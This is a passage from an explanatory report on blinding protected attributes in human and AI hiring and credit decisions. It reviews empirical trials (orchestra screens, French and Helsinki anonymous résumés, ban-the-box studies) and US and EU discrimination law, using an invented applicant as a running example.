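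Invented diagnoses were very rare, so the difference came mainly from omitting women's conditions or describing them vaguely. Rickman did not measure whether care managers would have made different decisions. But if a manager relied on Gemma's summary, redacting "Mrs. Smith" afterwards would not restore the missing mention of a chest infection.

*Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026), a study of summaries of people's life stories, found that models emphasized work for Black women and leisure for white women, and that larger models sometimes introduced more bias. Llama 3's result is a reason for employers to test the specific model they plan to use.

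### Booker's file in both orders

The hospital can send Booker's file through the same two steps in either order. The sentences below are invented.

| | Summarize, then redact | Redact, then summarize |
|---|---|---|
| The summarizer receives | The full file, including "Keisha Booker" and "Spelman College" | "Applicant 4471", with a degree from "[college]" |
| The summarizer writes | "Keisha Booker has six years of payroll experience. She would be a supportive addition to the team." | "The applicant has six years of payroll experience. They would be a capable addition to the team." |
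| The scorer receives | "[Name] has six years of payroll experience. They would be a supportive addition to the team." | The same text |
| If her name were Claire Booker | "Supportive" might become "capable", and redaction would leave either word in place | Nothing would change except by chance |

A summary can pass on the effect of a proxy even when the text is redacted first. Masking leaves Booker's dialect in her letter, and a summarizer biased against that dialect might write that she "would need to develop a more professional manner". The scorer would receive this judgment without the sentence that prompted it, so its input would not show that the judgment was based on grammar.

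### Designing what passes between components

The first rule is to redact before any person or model writes about the applicant. If a recruiter phones Booker and adds "friendly but informal" to her file, that note is a summary by someone who knows her name and has heard her voice, so the hospital should keep it from the scorer.

The summarizer should also pass on facts and leave evaluation to the scorer. Nghiem and colleagues recommend separating the two tasks. "Six years of payroll experience" is easy to check against the file, unlike "a supportive addition to the team." The scorer still has to judge Booker's suitability, but without her name and with the same criteria for everyone.

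A fixed form, like the one described earlier for extracting facts, is safer than factual prose. It requires an entry for every applicant, which makes omissions like those in the care summaries less likely, and it leaves little room for differences in wording. Style can also matter for reasons unrelated to race. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) found that models screening applications consistently preferred text from some models over others, even though the letters were comparable. An employer that passes prose to the scorer should therefore use the same summarizer for everyone.

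The size of the form limits how much it can reveal. Suppose it records payroll experience in whole years from 0 to 10 and has yes-or-no fields for a relevant degree, knowledge of Sage and volunteer bookkeeping. That allows 11 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 88 possible forms, which can carry at most log₂ 88 ≈ 6.5 bits. This is far less than a paragraph can hold, but a protected attribute with two values needs only one bit. A single field that rates communication as strong or weak could carry much of that bit. The hospital therefore has to examine each field as well as keep the form short.

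The hospital should test the summaries as well as the decisions. A tester can change the name in the original file and run the whole process up to the summary. If the summaries differ more between groups than between repeated runs or between names from the same group, the redaction has probably missed something.

Repeated runs can also flag unreliable summaries without anyone knowing the applicant's race. Nghiem and colleagues estimate that this would catch about three quarters of the extreme cases, and they suggest having a person review them. But their estimate relies on repeating the summary under all eight names. An employer would normally repeat it only under the applicant's own name, or with no name, and would probably catch fewer.

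## Does a blinded decision help the groups it is meant to protect?

Blinding helps a group when evaluators who saw names would have discriminated against it, and hurts the group when they would have favored it. Trials with human evaluators have found both effects. A blind decision can also be unfair even though swapping names would not change it, because the same test score or career gap can mean different things for different groups.

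### Musicians behind a screen

The best-known evidence comes from American orchestras. Until about 1980, women made up no more than 12% of any of the five highest-ranked orchestras. During the 1970s and 1980s, most major orchestras began putting a screen between the candidate and the jury in the early rounds, and some laid a carpet to muffle footsteps. Goldin and Rouse (2000), in *Orchestrating Impartiality*, used audition records from eight orchestras to compare rounds with and without a screen.

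In completely blind auditions, women were hired at a rate 2.2 percentage points below men's, while in other auditions their rate was 0.6 points above men's. This apparent harm to women may have arisen because screens encouraged more women to audition, including weaker players. Goldin and Rouse therefore looked at musicians who had played both with and without a screen, so that lasting differences in ability would cancel out. In the table, the numbers in brackets are counts of appearances, and the last two columns come from a regression that also adjusts for factors such as year and instrument.

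| Round | Women advanced without a screen | Women advanced with a screen | Effect of the screen on women relative to men (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary, no semifinal | 19.3% (93) | 28.6% (112) | +11.1 | 6.7 |
| Preliminary, before a semifinal | 13.3% (15) | 20.0% (20) | −2.5 | 25.1 |
| Semifinal | 56.8% (44) | 38.5% (65) | −23.5 | 13.3 |
| Final | 8.7% (23) | 23.5% (17) | +33.1 | 18.1 |

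All four estimates are less than two standard errors from zero, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The percentages for the final come from two successes in 23 appearances without a screen and four in 17 with one. Goldin and Rouse acknowledge the large standard errors but judge that the weight of the evidence favors the screen, and they attribute about a third of the rise in the share of women among new hires to it. Their 1997 working paper estimated that the screen raised a woman's chance of advancing by 50%, but only in certain preliminary rounds.

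Pallesen's *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination* (2019) finds it highly doubtful that comparing the same musicians with and without screens supports any conclusion. Pallesen worked from the published tables because the audition records are confidential. Fang and O'Flaherty's *Orchestrating Even More Impartiality* (2020) found that orchestras also hired more Asian musicians after they introduced blind auditions. Together, these studies make it plausible that screens helped, but they don't establish by how much.

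Goldin and Rouse suggest that the estimate for the semifinals is negative because juries that wanted more women in the final could deliberately advance them only when they could see who was playing. If so, the screen also removed a preference for women.

### Evaluators who favored the protected group

A French experiment found this effect on a larger scale. Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon ran it with the national employment agency in 2009 and 2010. According to J-PAL's *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*, 62% of the invited firms agreed to take part. The agency selected suitable applicants for each job, and the firm was randomly assigned to receive either ordinary or anonymous résumés. The anonymous résumés omitted the name, address, gender, nationality, photograph, age and family details. The researchers followed 1,268 applicants for 598 jobs and classed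 immigrants, children of immigrants and residents of deprived neighborhoods as minority candidates.

Firms interviewed minority candidates at a rate 2.4 percentage points below that of other candidates when résumés were ordinary, and 13 points below when they were anonymous. The gap in hiring also widened, by 3.7 points.

The firms in the experiment had volunteered, and J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes* reports that, when they saw full résumés, they were about twice as likely as other firms to interview minority candidates. They were also more forgiving of interruptions in a minority candidate's work history. Anonymous résumés still showed these interruptions but hid the minority status that had led firms to excuse them. The French government abandoned mandatory anonymity in 2015, partly because of these results. However, the experiment could not show what would have happened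 at the firms that declined to take part.

Australian officials showed a similar but weaker preference. Hiscox, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Going blind to see more clearly*, asked more than 2,100 public servants from 14 agencies to choose five of 16 fictional candidates for a senior post. One group saw CVs with numbers instead of names. Two other groups saw the same CVs with names, but with men's and women's names swapped between the two groups.

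A woman's name made a candidate 2.9% more likely to reach the shortlist than the same CV without a name, and a man's name made the candidate 3.2% less likely. Because the average candidate had a 5 in 16 chance, each effect is about one percentage point. Officials were 8.6% more likely to shortlist minority women when they could identify them, and 5.8% more likely to shortlist minority men. The largest effect was 22.2%, for an Indigenous woman. Hers was the only statistically significant result for an individual minority candidate, and it depends on a single CV.

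The officials knew they were in a study, and their choices did not lead to any hiring. Hiscox and colleagues excluded the few participants who guessed the study's purpose and found the same pattern, but they agree that a trial in real recruitment would be more convincing. The preference also varied widely. Officials in human resources were 41.4% more likely to choose minority women when they could identify them, while some agencies showed no significant preference. A single policy for all 14 agencies would therefore have affected candidates differently depending on the agency.

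### Blinding that narrowed the gap

*Anatomy of An Anonymous Hiring Pilot* (Kanninen, Kiviholma and Virkola, 2023) examines a pilot, mandatory for managers, in which the city of Helsinki hid applicants' identities for 13 job titles from February to December 2020. The human resources department sent managers each applicant's motivation letter and a summary of their experience, education and degree titles. It left out names, addresses, ages, languages, school names and the dates of past jobs. Managers saw the full files only after sending interview invitations.

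Kanninen and colleagues compared how the hiring gap between applicants with Finnish and foreign-sounding names changed for these job titles and for other city jobs. They estimate that anonymity eliminated the gap, even though managers learned the names before making their final choice. An earlier study by Åslund and Skans found that anonymity evened out interview invitations but led to more jobs only for women, not for immigrants.

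The Helsinki estimate comes from 99 openings, 2,773 applicants and 62 hires. About 7% of the city's applicants had foreign-sounding first names, so few of them must have been hired. Announcing anonymous recruitment also changed who applied. Applications increased, mainly because more women applied, and the share from people with foreign-sounding names fell. As with the orchestras, comparing success rates before and after blinding can mislead if the applicants have changed too.

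An experiment at a conference on computational neuroscience avoided that problem. In CEPR's *What hiding applicant names reveals about discrimination in evaluations* (2025), Haruka Uchida describes how 245 reviewers scored 657 submissions. Each submission went to two reviewers who saw the authors' names and two who did not. Reviewers who saw names gave lower scores to students and to applicants from outside the top 20 universities. Hiding the names shrank both gaps and essentially eliminated the difference in acceptance rates between students and senior researchers. It made no significant difference by gender.

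### Why the trials disagree

A simple subtraction explains much of the disagreement. If the gap is the majority's success rate minus the minority's, then

gap with names = gap without names + effect of the names

In France, this gives 2.4 ≈ 13 − 10.7. Minority candidates were far behind when their résumés had no names, and firms made up most of that gap when they knew who the candidates were. In Helsinki, names had the opposite effect. Blinding removes only the last term, the effect of knowing who the candidate is, so its result depends on which group the evaluators favor. It doesn't change the first term, which includes any disadvantage that earlier discrimination has left in the résumé.

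Letting employers opt in makes a bad result more likely, because the employers who volunteer may be those with the least bias to remove. When Helsinki later made anonymity optional, managers' characteristics predicted whether they used it, which they had not done during the pilot. Kanninen and colleagues could not determine in which direction this selection would shift the results.

The French and Helsinki results may also differ partly because the two schemes hid different information. The French résumés still showed gaps in employment, which were more common among minority applicants. Helsinki gave the length of an applicant's experience without dates, so managers could not see gaps. No trial has compared the two versions, but the contrast is a reason for the hospital to hide Keisha Booker's eleven-month gap if it hides her name.

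The same subtraction applies to language models. Nine of the thirteen newer models in Gao and colleagues' audit favored Black names, so hiding names from one of those models would slightly lower Black applicants' average callback rate. Hiding dialect would probably raise it, since Törnberg found a large dialect penalty. An employer that wants equal treatment has reason to hide both, but hiding names may disappoint one that wants to advance more Black applicants.

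### Ban the box

Hiding a fact can also lead evaluators to guess it. More than 30 US states and many cities have adopted "ban the box" laws, which typically remove the question about criminal records from job applications. Supporters hoped the laws would help Black men, who are more likely to have a record.

Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 fictitious applications from young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after laws barred employers from asking about criminal records on job applications. They varied the race suggested by the name and whether the applicant had a felony conviction. At companies that had asked about records, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the question was removed and 43% more afterward.

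Agan and Starr think that, without the answer, the employers relied on an exaggerated impression of how often Black men have convictions. A Black applicant with no record could no longer say so on the form.

It is less clear whether the laws reduced employment. Doleac and Hansen, in *Does "Ban the Box" Help or Hurt Low-Skilled Workers?*, compared places and years with and without the laws and estimated that the laws lowered employment among young, low-skilled men by 3.4 percentage points for Black men and 2.3 for Hispanic men. Burton and Wasser (2025), in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, corrected errors in how the earlier work had recorded the laws. The result held in one national survey, but a second, much larger survey showed no significant effect.

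*Ban-the-Box Laws* (Kaestner and Wang, 2024) extended the analysis to 2019, when many more laws covered private employers. For young Black men without a four-year degree, it found a drop of 3 to 4 points between 2004 and 2014, a rise of 2 points between 2014 and 2019, and no significant effect over the whole period. The early drop came mainly from laws that covered only state government jobs. Kaestner and Wang consider it implausible that laws covering so few jobs had such a large effect.

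These findings don't contradict Agan and Starr's. A callback experiment measures how employers responded after removing the question, while employment figures also include people whose employers never asked it or kept asking. Kaestner and Wang cite a Minneapolis-area survey in which 21% of businesses still had the question on their forms despite the law. An applicant who gets no callback from one company may also find work at another. There is therefore good evidence that employers relied on race instead when choosing whom to call back, but only weak evidence that this affected employment.

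In automated hiring, the danger is greatest when a system hides a relevant fact but leaves a proxy visible. If the hospital deleted convictions from its files but kept names, a language model might guess who has a conviction from associations with names in its training text. A tester can check for this by running the same paired audit on names before and after each deletion. If the callback gap grows, the model has probably started to use names as a substitute for the deleted fact.

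### When the same score means different things

Computer scientists use the term "fairness through unawareness" for withholding group membership from an evaluator. The main theoretical objection is that a measure may be accurate for one group and biased for another, and an evaluator who does not know a person's group cannot correct for this.

Suppose the hospital gives every applicant a payroll test. The test measures group A's ability correctly but understates group B's by 5 points, perhaps because some questions use unfamiliar expressions. With θ as a person's true ability, the scores are

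score_A = θ

score_B = θ − 5

A blind cutoff of 70 accepts members of group A whose true ability, θ, is at least 70. Group B's scores understate ability by 5 points, so its members need θ − 5 ≥ 70, or a true ability of at least 75. Applying the same cutoff to both groups therefore holds group B to a higher standard of ability.

The table compares this rule with one that adds 5 points to group B's scores. Both groups are assumed to be the same size and to have the same bell curve of true ability, with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10. The flip rate here comes from changing only the group label.

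| Rule | True ability needed, A | True ability needed, B | Advanced, A | Advanced, B | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same cutoff of 70 for everyone | 70 | 75 | 50% | 31% | 0% |
| Add 5 points for group B | 70 | 70 | 50% | 50% | 19% |
| Add 5 points for group B, but the test understates by only 2 | 70 | 67 | 50% | 62% | 19% |

About 19% of group B have a true ability between 70 and 75 and lose their place under the blind rule. A paired audit would still give the blind rule a perfect result, and it would flag the second rule, the only one of the three that requires the same true ability from both groups.

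Employment gaps in France may be a real case of this kind. In 2009, unemployment was 15% among immigrants and 8% among other residents, so an immigrant's employment gap may have reflected the job market more than ability. The firms' leniency toward minority candidates would then have corrected for this. But the published results do not include the job performance of the people hired, so the leniency could also have been simple preference.

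### The case against correcting by group

The third row of the table shows the main practical difficulty. To add the right number of points, the hospital has to know how large the error is, which requires a measure of ability more trustworthy than the test. Supervisors' ratings are an obvious candidate, but supervisors may be biased, and they rate only the people the hospital hired.

The correction also requires reliable data on each applicant's group. Many employers keep such data apart from applications, as California requires, and some applicants decline to provide it. If an employer guessed race from names, every applicant it misclassified would get the wrong adjustment. Even with perfect data, the correction would be wrong for some applicants because 5 points is an average. A member of group B who had no trouble with the wording would gain 5 points they had never lost, and one who lost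 10 would still be 5 short.

Once an employer accepts group membership as evidence, it can also count against people. Test scores contain luck, so the best estimate of someone's ability usually lies between their score and the average for people like them. Suppose 80% of the variation in scores reflects real ability, and that group A averages 70 and group B averages 60 on an otherwise unbiased test. For two people who both score 70, the estimates are

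A: 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 70 = 70

B: 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 60 = 68

Economists call this accurate statistical discrimination. It improves predictions on average, but it marks down a person in group B because of other people's scores. Anyone who defends the 5-point correction for its accuracy alone needs a reason to reject this one.

Both adjustments treat people with the same score differently because of their group, which discrimination law restricts. The hospital can sometimes avoid this conflict by fixing the test. If a few questions cause the error, the hospital can replace them for everyone, so that a blind cutoff works as intended. If it can't find the cause, it can give the test less weight or drop it.

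### The same problem inside a model

The objection also applies to in-model debiasing. Suppose a model has learned to add 5 points to group B's test scores. The training penalty for matched pairs, λ · |f(x) − f(x′)|, then equals 5λ for every pair, so training tends to remove the correction. A perfectly counterfactually invariant model must treat a score of 70 the same under either name, as a blinded scorer does.

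An edit that moves activations to a midpoint might leave the same 5-point difference between the groups. If the model's correction grew in proportion to an applicant's position along the edited direction, the edited model would add about 2.5 points to everyone's score. Group A would then need a true ability of 67.5 and group B 72.5. This is only a calculation, since nobody has tested such an edit on a model that had learned a justified correction.

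Under architectural isolation, a component with access to the applicant's group could still correct the test score and pass only the result to the scorer, which would remain blind to group. The system as a whole would still treat people differently by group, and the hospital would have to defend that choice. But the correction would be a visible number in one place, which is easier to examine than a tendency spread across a model's parameters.

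### What the decision loses

Hiding proxies can also remove facts the employer needs, such as a language that patients speak or how demanding a college's degree was.

The trials that tested whether blinding lowers the quality of decisions found no loss. Uchida followed every submission for five years, including rejected ones, and blind scores predicted citations and publication as well as scores from reviewers who knew the authors did. This evidence is stronger because a famous name can itself attract citations, which should have given the reviewers who saw names an advantage. Uchida's further analysis suggests that blinding did little harm because it removed biases that did not help reviewers predict quality. Reviewers had been too pessimistic about the quality of students' papers, and the gap between universities was consistent with a simple preference for prestigious ones.

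Helsinki's case is closer to the hospital's, since the city hid languages and schools as well as names. Kanninen and colleagues found no effect on how long new employees stayed or how much they earned. However, 62 hires are too few to rule out a modest loss, and wages in a public job may be a poor measure of performance. The city also left out occupations it struggled to staff, such as nursing, where mistakenly rejecting a suitable person might do more harm.

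Parasurama and Sedoc found that deleting gender clues eventually made an automated screening model worse at predicting callbacks, though callbacks are a poor measure of job performance.

The hospital could measure what it loses by redacting files if it scored past applicants from both full and redacted files and compared each set of scores with later performance. It would have performance data only for people it had hired, so it could not tell how many good applicants it would have missed using either version. It could help to run a temporary trial in which the hospital also interviews a few randomly chosen applicants who rank low on redacted files but high on full ones.

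A fixed form can keep Booker's degree and bookkeeping experience without naming her college or church, but a language is harder to separate from ethnicity. If the job requires Tamil, the form has to include it, and the scorer can guess the ethnic background of most applicants who speak it. Otherwise, the hospital loses little by leaving out the languages line.

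## Does the law look at what a system sees or at what it decides?

Discrimination law covers both a system's inputs and its decisions. A disparate treatment claim depends on the reason for a decision, and the information the decision component received is evidence about that reason. Because disparate impact claims depend on results, an employer can lose one even if its system never received applicants' names. US federal agencies have largely stopped using disparate impact since 2025, but rejected applicants can still sue over it, and several states have written their own rules for automated decisions.

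### Claims about the reason

In a disparate treatment case, the applicant must show that the employer acted because of a protected attribute, so not knowing about the attribute is a strong defense. In *Raytheon v. Hernandez* (2003), a company refused to rehire a man who had left after a positive drug test, and the employee who rejected him said she had not known about his addiction. The Supreme Court observed that, if that was true, she could not have rejected him because of a disability. A hospital that keeps Keisha Booker's name from its scorer can make the same argument.

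The argument fails if a manager adopted the postal-code rule to exclude Black applicants, even if the scorer never learns anyone's name.

A debiased model still receives the name. That alone isn't illegal, since recruiters read names every day, but the employer can no longer say that the decision component had no access to it. If changing the name changes the decision, Booker can argue that the hospital treated her differently because of race, regardless of anyone's intent. The hospital can answer that disparate treatment requires a discriminatory motive and that a model's learned association is not a motive. Courts have not yet settled which argument is correct.

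An accurate group average is not a defense to discrimination. In *Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), a city department made women pay more into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII, although the average was correct. An employer therefore can't lower an applicant's test score because her group scores lower on average.

### Claims about results

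Disparate impact began with *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs, which excluded far more Black workers than white ones, and it could not show that either requirement measured ability to do the work. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. A case now has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity.
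2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business.
3. The applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

Neither architectural isolation nor in-model debiasing is a defense at the first step. The hospital's three-year experience rule ignores names but still advances fewer people from group B, so the hospital would have to defend it as necessary.

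The design of a system can still affect the case. An applicant normally has to identify the practice that caused the disparity, but Title VII lets a court treat the whole process as one practice if its parts can't be separated for analysis. If a system has separate extraction and scoring steps, an expert can find where the disparity arises. If a single language model reads the file and ranks the applicant, the court may have to treat it as one practice.

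Fair treatment at a later stage of selection doesn't excuse discrimination at an earlier one. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency used a test that excluded a disproportionate number of Black candidates, then promoted a high share of the Black candidates who passed. The Supreme Court rejected the balanced final result as a defense. A recruiter who corrects for a skewed shortlist therefore doesn't protect the hospital from a claim by someone who was left off the list.

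### Federal agencies since 2025

In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". An executive order directs agencies but can't repeal a statute. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), the order led the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to drop the disparate-impact theory.

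The largest change to a regulation came in lending. Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and since 1977 it had recognized an "effects test", the credit version of disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test in a rule that took effect on July 21, 2026. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the agency had already told Congress it was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead.

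CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) bases the change on the statute's wording. Title VII covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker, and the Fair Housing Act covers those that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. Both phrases refer to effects, whereas the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits only discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics.

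Opponents of the CFPB's position can reasonably reply that in *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court recognized disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, including under a section on real-estate transactions that has no wording about effects. They can also point to congressional committee reports on the credit statute that named *Griggs* as a guide. The CFPB answers that the housing section contains an exemption for appraisers that would be pointless if only intent counted, while the credit statute has no comparable exemption, and that committee reports can't override the text.

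The Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit statute allows disparate impact claims. The CFPB counts two appeals courts that have found it does and two that have assumed so, though it considers their analysis thin. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation, so the rule may not survive. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association sued to overturn the rule on October 29, 2026. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* appears to cover the same case, which it describes as the second challenge.

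While the rule stands, intent matters more than inputs in credit. The rule covers only deliberate proxies, so a model that learned to mark down applicants from certain postal codes would probably fall outside it unless someone at the lender intended this or knowingly took advantage of it. Lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they may keep estimating applicants' demographics to test their own decisions. The agency declined, saying such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

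But mortgage lenders can't ignore results. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* notes that disparate impact liability remains under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws.

In June 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines for employment are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports that the opinion would limit liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Disparate results would then serve as evidence of discriminatory intent. An employer would only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose, which is much easier than showing that it is necessary.

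The opinion binds only the EEOC, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out, and leaves Title VII unchanged. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that private and state-law claims continue. The hospital is now less likely to face a federal investigation, but Booker could still sue.

The EEOC has since gone further, voting 2–1 in July to propose ending the annual form on which larger employers report their workers' sex, race and ethnicity. Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, quotes the EEOC's view that the data are "unnecessary to enforce anti-discrimination laws". The form counts employees, not applicants, so it cannot show whom a screening tool rejected, but it does allow comparisons between employers.

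Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency then sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, apparently those containing the four-fifths rule. On October 29 the agency also revoked its guidance on arrest and conviction records, according to Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance*.

### Less discriminatory alternatives

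The third step of a disparate impact case bears most directly on how engineers build a model, because they can often produce many models that perform about equally well. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) describes a search for a less discriminatory alternative at Upstart, a consumer lender. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, had objected to Upstart's use of educational details such as the name of an applicant's college. In 2020 the two agreed to let Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, investigate.

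Relman Colfax first found a legally relevant difference between Black and white applicants' approval rates. It then built models from different combinations of input features and measured the disparity each produced. One model had a smaller disparity but performed somewhat worse. The firm considered the loss in performance acceptable, but there is no clear legal standard for how large a loss is too large. The search took so long that Upstart had updated its model before the investigation ended.

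Each combination in that search hid some features from the model, so each was a different isolation design. Trying them all is rarely practical, since 20 features give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. Black and colleagues suggest looking for the cause of the disparity across the whole process, including the outcome the model predicts. A debiased model could also serve as an alternative, but an edit that removes the influence of names won't close a gap caused by differences in experience.

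"Less discriminatory" depends on the measure too. Suppose Booker's lawyers propose that the hospital require two years of payroll experience instead of three. The earlier pool of 200 applicants gives these results:

| Experience required | Group A advanced | Group B advanced | B's selection rate ÷ A's | B's rejection rate ÷ A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | 60% | 40% | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| Two years | 80% | 60% | 0.75 | 2.0 |

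The lower requirement brings the hospital closer to satisfying the four-fifths rule. But the gap between the groups' selection rates is 20 points under either requirement, and group B's rejection rate rises from 1.5 times group A's to twice group A's. The hospital could also object that applicants with two years of experience make more mistakes. Under the Justice Department's opinion, as Knappenberger describes it, an alternative would have to be equally effective, so even a small loss in effectiveness might rule out the lower requirement.

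New Jersey has moved in the other direction. In December 2025, its civil rights agency adopted a rule that covers employment, housing, home lending and other fields. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued on September 3, 2026, as Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*. The association claims that in housing and home lending, the rule makes the business prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists. It argues that the surest way to comply is to make race-conscious choices that federal law forbids. No judge had ruled when Romero wrote. If the association describes the burden correctly, a lender could at best show that it had searched reasonably, since it could not test every possible model.

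### Workday

The leading case on automated hiring is against Workday, which sells human resources software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, sued the company in 2023, saying that employers using its software had repeatedly rejected him. Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed in 2024, accepting that a software vendor could be liable as an agent of the employers that use its tools. In May 2025 she let applicants over 40 join the age discrimination claim as a group.

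Lin's ruling of June 22, 2026 concerned later amendments. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she held California law can apply to applicants and jobs elsewhere because Workday allegedly took part in the discrimination from its headquarters in the state. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it.

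She also let a disability claim proceed over "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment. Workday says its technology considers only job qualifications, not protected traits. Even if that is true, it doesn't defeat this claim, because an employment gap is not a protected trait and could easily be treated as information about qualifications. The Americans with Disabilities Act also covers selection standards that discriminate in effect, so the plaintiffs may not need to prove that anyone meant to exclude disabled people.

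A fixed form without dates would keep Booker's employment gap from the scorer. A debiased model would still see the gap, and the experiments on names and race provide little evidence about whether the model would ignore it. Lin's ruling only allows the claims to go forward and doesn't find that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

### State and city rules

Some local rules name particular proxies or require particular tests.

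| Rule | Start | What it covers | Isolated system | Debiased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Human Rights Act, AI amendment | January 1, 2026 | AI with discriminatory effects in employment, and zip codes used as a proxy | Can leave out the zip code but remains liable for effects | Has to avoid using a visible zip code as a proxy and remains liable for effects |
| California employment regulations | October 1, 2025 | Automated systems and selection criteria, including proxies, that discriminate | Removes the proxies the employer has listed, but others may remain | Leaves the proxies in the input, so its use of them matters |
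| New York City Local Law 144 | Enforced since July 5, 2023 | A yearly independent audit of results by sex, race and ethnicity | Needs the audit | Needs the audit |

Illinois law covers both a system's inputs and its results. It prohibits using zip codes as a proxy for a protected class, but an employer might still use them for other purposes, such as estimating commuting time. Leaving them out avoids a dispute about purpose. California's definition of a proxy is not limited to a single input, so removing a fixed list of inputs does not guarantee compliance.

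New York City's audit compares groups' selection rates or scores, so a paired audit of names would not satisfy it, however well the system performed. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so the hospital could publish a ratio of 0.67 and comply with the audit requirement while giving rejected applicants evidence for a disparate impact claim. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output carries the most weight in the decision or can overrule other factors. An employer that treats the score as a minor consideration may therefore fall outside the law without changing the model.

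Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. It required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, which it defined to include both unlawful treatment and unlawful impact. The legislature later postponed the law's start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, and lawmakers continued to debate replacing its main duties. The 2024 text may therefore not be a reliable guide to what Colorado now requires of employers.

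### The European Union

European law also covers both the reasons for a decision and its results. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favorably on a protected ground. It doesn't require a hostile motive, and employers can justify it only in narrow circumstances. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. An employer can justify the practice by showing that it serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary.

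A Bulgarian case, *CHEZ* (2015), shows how the law handles an address proxy. An electricity company installed its meters six to seven meters above the ground in a mostly Roma district, where residents could not easily read them. It installed them much lower elsewhere. The EU's Court of Justice held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons related to ethnic origin. Otherwise it could still be indirect discrimination, unless the company could justify it. The woman who complained was not Roma, but the practice put her at the same disadvantage as her neighbors.

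Isolation helps a European employer answer a claim that an applicant's name influenced the decision. But neither isolation nor debiasing justifies a criterion that the system still uses and that disadvantages a group. A debiased model may also carry more legal risk in Europe than in the US, because an applicant whose result changes with her name would not have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate.

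The EU's AI Act (2024) adds duties for high-risk systems, which include most tools for screening job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness. Providers must manage risks, examine their data for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination, log events and make human oversight possible. The Act sets no maximum gap between groups and doesn't require a provider to choose isolation or debiasing.

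These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. The dates in the 2024 text may no longer hold, so providers need to check the Act as amended.

Article 10(5) lets providers of high-risk systems process especially sensitive data, such as ethnicity, religion or health, to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if the processing is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not suffice. They must also restrict access, prevent other parties from obtaining the data, and delete the data once they have corrected the bias.

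The condition about synthetic data could rule out some uses. A provider that can debias its model using synthetic scenarios, as Karvonen and Marks did, may not need real applicants' ethnicity at that stage. It would have a stronger case for using real data to check whether its selection rates differ between groups, since it can't do that with invented applicants.

### Is training with protected labels disparate treatment?

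Several debiasing methods use race or sex labels during training, even if the finished model never receives them. The main US legal dispute over in-model debiasing is whether this is disparate treatment. The dispute also affects isolated systems whose scorers learn from labeled data.

The best argument that in-model debiasing is disparate treatment starts from *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven gave firefighters a promotion exam, saw that white candidates had done much better than Black ones, and discarded the results for fear of a disparate impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment of the candidates who had earned promotion, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit. Training that penalizes unequal selection rates similarly uses results by race to change who gets the job. The change comes before the decision instead of after,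 but the applicant who loses a place is no better off.

Title VII also forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cutoffs by race, and training could lead a model to do this indirectly. A model that can see names and is rewarded for equal rates might learn to require less experience for B names than for A names. The CFPB makes a related constitutional argument that disparate impact liability encourages lenders to balance results by race.

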